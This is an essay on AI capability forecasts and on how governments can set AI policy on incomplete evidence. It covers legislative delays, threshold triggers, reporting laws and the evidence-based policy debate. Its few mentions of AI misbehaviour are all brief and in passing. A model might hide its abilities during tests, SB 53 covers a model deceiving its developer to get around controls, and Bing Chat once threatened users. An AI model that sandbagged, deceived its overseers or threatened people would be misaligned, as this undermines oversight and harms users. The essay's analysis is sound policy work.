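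Google's recovery is further evidence that a company's progress doesn't depend mainly on its internal AI. If it did, a company with weaker internal models should fall behind. Google seemed to have fallen behind by mid-2026, but its newest models now compete with the best. Tadepalli grants that Google may still be behind on unreleased models, so the recovery is limited evidence.

Other forecasters thought a large revision was overdue. Cotra called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and argued that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating over the next year. Extrapolating from research taste also gives 2027, even without further acceleration, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the uncertain 80% figure.

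Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people were going too far, and put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz also complained that many forecasters should have revised months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace of progress. A forecaster who had believed the companies would have expected something like METR's result and had less reason to revise. In August, Brendan Halstead noted that some of the input data in the AI Futures Project's model had not been updated since December.

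Lifland's August forecast can be used to estimate how strong the evidence would have to be. It gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. A straight line between these points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. A superhuman researcher is a harder milestone, so Lifland's probability for it was presumably lower. To raise the probability from 18% to 50%, METR's finding would have to be about 4.6 times as likely if a superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't.

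That seems high for one report. A company could have doubled its pace through hiring, more experiments or a run of successful ideas, and still be years from replacing its researchers. If the finding had a 75% chance in the first case and 25% in the second, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability rises from 18% to 40%. That would be a very large revision for three months, and it is close to Mowshowitz's estimate. Lifland and colleagues also used other evidence, such as Anthropic's automation figures, which could justify a larger revision. But most of that evidence comes from the same company and partly reflects the same speed-up, so it shouldn't count in full.

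Forecasters have good reason to bring forward their dates for automated AI research, though the evidence supports "about as likely as not" better than "probably". They have less reason to revise their estimates of the later steps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updates strongly towards earlier automation of AI research but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. Tadepalli argues that METR's report contains no evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon match experts in other fields, where collecting data may take much longer. A forecaster who accepted that argument could bring forward the date of automated AI research by years and leave the probability of superintelligence in 2027 almost unchanged.

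Half of the filtered model's surviving simulations contain a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. If none exists by the end of that month, those simulations will be wrong, and that will be evidence of about 2 to 1 in favour of a model that put the milestone much later. Outsiders may have to wait longer to check, because a company could use such a system internally for months before anyone else knows.

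## Deciding on AI policy before the evidence is complete

A forecaster can correct a wrong date the next day, but governments take months or years to pass a law and often as long to change it, so they legislate on evidence that will be out of date when the law applies. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed, but acting too early may entrench measures that don't work. For example, a law could require a safety test that stops being informative within a year because every new model passes it, and companies would have to keep running it long afterward. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help governments with this dilemma, but they don't recommend specific policies.

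### How delays add up

Suppose testers measure the time horizon of the best models, and a rule based on that measurement takes effect $L$ months later. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it will by then have grown by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}.$$

The delay $L$ includes the publication lag, the time lawmakers take to decide, and the implementation lag, which runs from the decision to the day the rule applies.

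| Months from measurement to action | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 21 | 38 times | 8 times |

On METR's flat success curves, an eightfold increase in a model's time horizon roughly triples its odds of completing any particular task. The harm depends on what the task is, so the increase doesn't imply eight times the risk.

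The 18-month row uses the implementation lag in a real proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers of the most advanced models follow safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three serious bills before Congress, but calls time its biggest problem because most of its provisions would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027 using measurements from that March, those provisions would apply from December 2028, 21 months after the measurements.

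Two parts of the draft reduce the damage from this delay. The Commerce Secretary could order a dangerous model halted almost as soon as the bill became law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. This would change $d$. If the limit lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, a 12-month delay would allow growth by a factor of 2.8 instead of eight.

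Shorter legal deadlines don't always help, because officials may not know what rules to write. The July version of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, gave officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). In a critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

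A government can also allow for the delay by acting at a lower capability level. Suppose it wants safeguards in place when models reach a 40-hour horizon, and it needs 12 months to prepare them. If the horizon doubles every four months, it should start at five hours, and if the horizon doubles every seven months, it should start at 12 hours. Starting at five hours would put the safeguards in place nine months early if progress turned out to be slow, while starting at 12 hours would put them in place five months late if progress turned out to be fast.

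### Monetary policy and revised data

A rule can look excellent on past data and still give bad advice at the time. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the main interest rate that the US central bank controls:

$$R = 1 + 1.5\,\pi + 0.5\,y.$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation over the past year and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 3% and no output gap, the formula gives a rate of 5.5%. It matched the central bank's decisions from 1987 to 1992 so well that people began to judge policy by it.

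Taylor had used revised figures that nobody had when the decisions were made. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, showed that the formula gave considerably different recommendations with the figures available at the time. The working paper of the same title, Orphanides (1997), reconstructed those figures from the central bank's internal forecasts. The two sets of recommendations typically differed by about 0.6 percentage points, and at most by nearly two. Most of the average difference came from different estimates of the output gap, which averaged −1.25% in staff estimates at the time and −0.23% in data from 1994. Assuming that the interest rate would stay at the previous quarter's level would have predicted it better than using the formula with real-time data.

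In the revised data, the central bank seemed to have kept rates unusually low in 1992, which observers attributed to strains in the financial system. But the rate was higher than the formula recommended with the data available at the time, because early figures made the recovery look weaker than it was. Following the formula would not have prevented every mistake, either. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) found that applying it to the data available in the 1970s would have led to policies not very different from those of that inflationary decade.

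Revised data aren't misleading for every purpose. Croushore and Evans (2002), in *Data revisions and the identification of monetary policy shocks*, estimated how the economy responds to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and got broadly similar results after allowing for what the central bank could have known. Revised data are most misleading for judging rules that depend on the current value of something hard to measure. Kozicki (2004) points out in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy* that even the latest figures are uncertain, so a reassessment of an old decision may not be final.

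An AI rule could fail in the same way. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards whenever METR's estimated doubling time fell below 150 days. METR's switch to new test tasks in January 2026 would have pushed the estimate below that limit and triggered the rule, even though the models had not changed. Anyone who proposes such a rule should test it on the versions of the data that officials would have had at the time.

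### Fixed triggers

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler rule, under which the government would automatically send people money at the start of a recession, without waiting for economists to agree that one had begun. That agreement can take a long time. The committee that dates US recessions took until December 1992 to announce that a recession had ended in March 1991.

The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The unemployment rate comes out quickly and later revisions are usually small, so the rule avoids most of the problems Orphanides found with the output gap. On current data, it signaled every US recession from 1970 to 2020 within months of its start, with no false alarms in between. In late 1959, it signaled a recession several months before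 one began.

The Sahm rule signaled a recession again in July 2024, when unemployment averaged 4.13% over three months, up 0.53 points from a low of 3.6%. Sahm herself had warned that the signal might be wrong, because part of the rise came from more people looking for work, not from layoffs. The economy kept growing, so if the automatic payments had been law, the government would have sent them out when there was no recession.

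AI companies' safety frameworks contain similar triggers, called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before developing it further or releasing it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so. That year several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that instead waits for tests to prove a danger will have fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous models, especially if a model can hide its abilities during tests.

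Sahm could choose the threshold for her recession indicator, a half-percentage-point rise in unemployment, by checking it against past recessions. Designers of AI thresholds have no past catastrophes to check them against, so they have to argue for them from expert judgement and smaller harms. A company that makes a voluntary commitment also runs many of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the commitment.

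A legal trigger would remove some of that discretion. Anthropic's proposed bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than \$1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define catastrophic risk. Officials can check Sahm's half-point threshold against monthly unemployment data, but they would have to predict the harm from a model, and two officials with the same test results could disagree. A capability threshold is easier to check, though a model that crosses it may never hurt anyone.

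### False alarms, late action and irreversible choices

How sensitive a trigger should be depends on how much harm comes from missing a dangerous model and how much from stopping a safe one. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A sensitive trigger catches 95% of the dangerous models but also stops 40% of the safe ones. A less sensitive trigger catches 60% of the dangerous models and stops only 5% of the safe ones.

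| | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive trigger | 0.5 | 36 |
| Strict trigger | 4 | 4.5 |

The sensitive trigger prevents 3.5 more misses but causes 31.5 more false alarms. It is therefore worth having if missing a dangerous model is more than nine times as bad as stopping a safe one. People who agree on every test result can still choose different triggers because they disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

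For a single decision, let $F$ be the cost of acting when there was no danger, and $M$ the extra cost of failing to act when there was. Acting is better if the probability of danger is above

$$\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If failing to act on a real threat would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability that the threat is real exceeds 1%. This calculation assumes that governments must act now or never, but they can usually wait for more evidence.

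Suppose there is a 20% chance that a type of model will cause \$20 billion of harm, and safeguards costing \$3 billion would prevent all of it. Never acting has an expected cost of \$4 billion, so acting now is better. But if evidence due in a year will show conclusively whether the danger is real, and the safeguards will still work then, waiting is better still. The government would pay the \$3 billion only if the danger is real, for an expected cost of \$0.6 billion.

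Now suppose \$15 billion of the harm becomes unavoidable during that year. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (15 + 3), or \$3.6 billion, so the government should act now. With these figures, acting now is better whenever more than \$12 billion of the harm becomes unavoidable.

The result also depends on whether the government can undo the measure. If it can repeal the safeguards after a year and recover \$2 billion of their cost, acting now costs \$3 billion if the danger is real and \$1 billion if it isn't, or \$1.4 billion on average. Acting early is then better if more than \$4 billion of harm would become unavoidable during the wait. The case for early action is therefore strongest when a reversible measure could prevent irreversible harm. A law with an expiry date is easier to justify on weak evidence than a permanent one.

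Some AI decisions are much harder to undo than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after people have downloaded them. A government that waits to restrict releases of weights may act too late to stop the most dangerous ones.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence comes. If companies keep their incidents private, the government may know no more after a year than before, and the danger may have grown in the meantime.

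### Are the probabilities good enough?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Insurers can derive probabilities from similar past events, but human extinction caused by AI has no precedent. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes it look more reliable than it is.

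In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. If a policy were justified only when this risk reached 1%, a government could justify or reject it by choosing which group to consult.

One reply is that a government that rejects a measure worth taking at a 1% risk is acting as if the risk were lower, even if it refuses to name a number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a state needs reasons its citizens can examine before it restricts what they do, and that one person's intuition about extinction isn't such a reason. That is a fair demand to make of strong restrictions, but it is less convincing when the people who bear the risk have no more say than the companies a law would restrict.

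Many decisions also don't require a precise probability. A measure worth taking if the risk is at least 0.1% is justified on either group's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning and recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing records applies to only part of the calculation. Forecasters have a record of predicting when capabilities arrive, though many of their dates were too late. They have no such record for how likely a catastrophe is once a capability exists. A government can therefore use forecasts more confidently to decide when safeguards must be ready than to decide how much those safeguards are worth. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against an expensive, permanent measure that depends on one probability of extinction, but it gives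 no reason to reject measures that are cheap, temporary or aimed at smaller harms.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that AI risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, replies that this standard can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence.

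"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that the existing evidence is biased in ways that more research alone won't fix. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in February 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so subtle or long-term harms get less attention. Past safety is also weak evidence about unprecedented accidents, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

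Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. They list 15 process measures for AI, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these, while the United States had only a government AI institute.

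Their paper also points out that five of the 17 authors on the other side had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. A note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, and Casper and colleagues object mainly that the proposal gave regulators no definite role in any of it. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all later worked on the 2026 report that describes the evidence dilemma, and Narayanan advised its authors.

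Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible for a form but less so for an outside assessment that delays a release. Process rules can also backfire. They quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court, and they take this as a reason to make documentation compulsory. But if a law requires companies to hand over their documents without specifying what they must document, staff may write less.

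### Reporting laws and the delays they leave

Several governments have adopted process rules since that exchange. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, the shortest general deadline in *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of state and international rules.

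| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it speeds up | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the European Commission gained enforcement powers in August | Incident reports to regulators | Noticing the incident; public disclosure |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Noticing the incident; public disclosure, mainly in yearly summaries |
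| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports to the state | Noticing the incident; acting on the report |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests before internal or public use | Passing the bill, then 18 months for most measures |
| White House demand for outside auditors | Companies have until 31 December | Independent access to internal evidence | Whatever auditors can't publish |

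These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when it happens. If a company takes 60 days to notice the incident, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 shortens the total delay from 75 days to 63. Better monitoring could save much more time than a stricter deadline.

The public often has to wait longer than the regulator for incident data. Companies send their incident reports to California confidentially, and the state will publish anonymous, combined figures once a year, starting in January 2027. An incident from January 2026 could be missing from public figures for almost a year, and would then appear only as part of a total. Outside forecasters also need the dates of individual incidents to correct recent counts for reporting delay, and a yearly total doesn't include them.

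SB 53's definitions leave other gaps. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses fit neither description, though they could be the best early evidence of danger.

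SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risk assessments before release, and to review their safety frameworks every year, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. The release report does not inform the public about a model that a company has used internally for months without releasing it. A framework that is nearly due for its yearly review may also have been written for much weaker models.

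Federal law could replace these state rules or add to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from mid-2026 that closely followed the laws in California and New York and a bill in Illinois, and it treats the override of state law as one of the draft's main issues. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. When evidence about a model's safety is missing, a licensing law like this makes the company wait until it satisfies the regulator, whereas a reporting law lets the model stay in use until someone shows that it is dangerous.

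Outside evaluators can shorten the wait for internal evidence more than any reporting deadline can. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. For now, access depends largely on what companies agree to. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations told Senate leaders in September that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes, and asked for mandatory independent audits. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic illustrates their point. Casper and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of such documents and giving the authorities the full one, which would protect trade secrets without withholding information from officials.

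Faster incident reporting doesn't guarantee a faster response. SB 53 lets the state fine companies that violate the law, but it doesn't let the office that receives incident reports stop a model. If a report in January 2027 described an immediate danger, state officials could know about it within 24 hours and still have to rely on the company, a court or the federal government to act.
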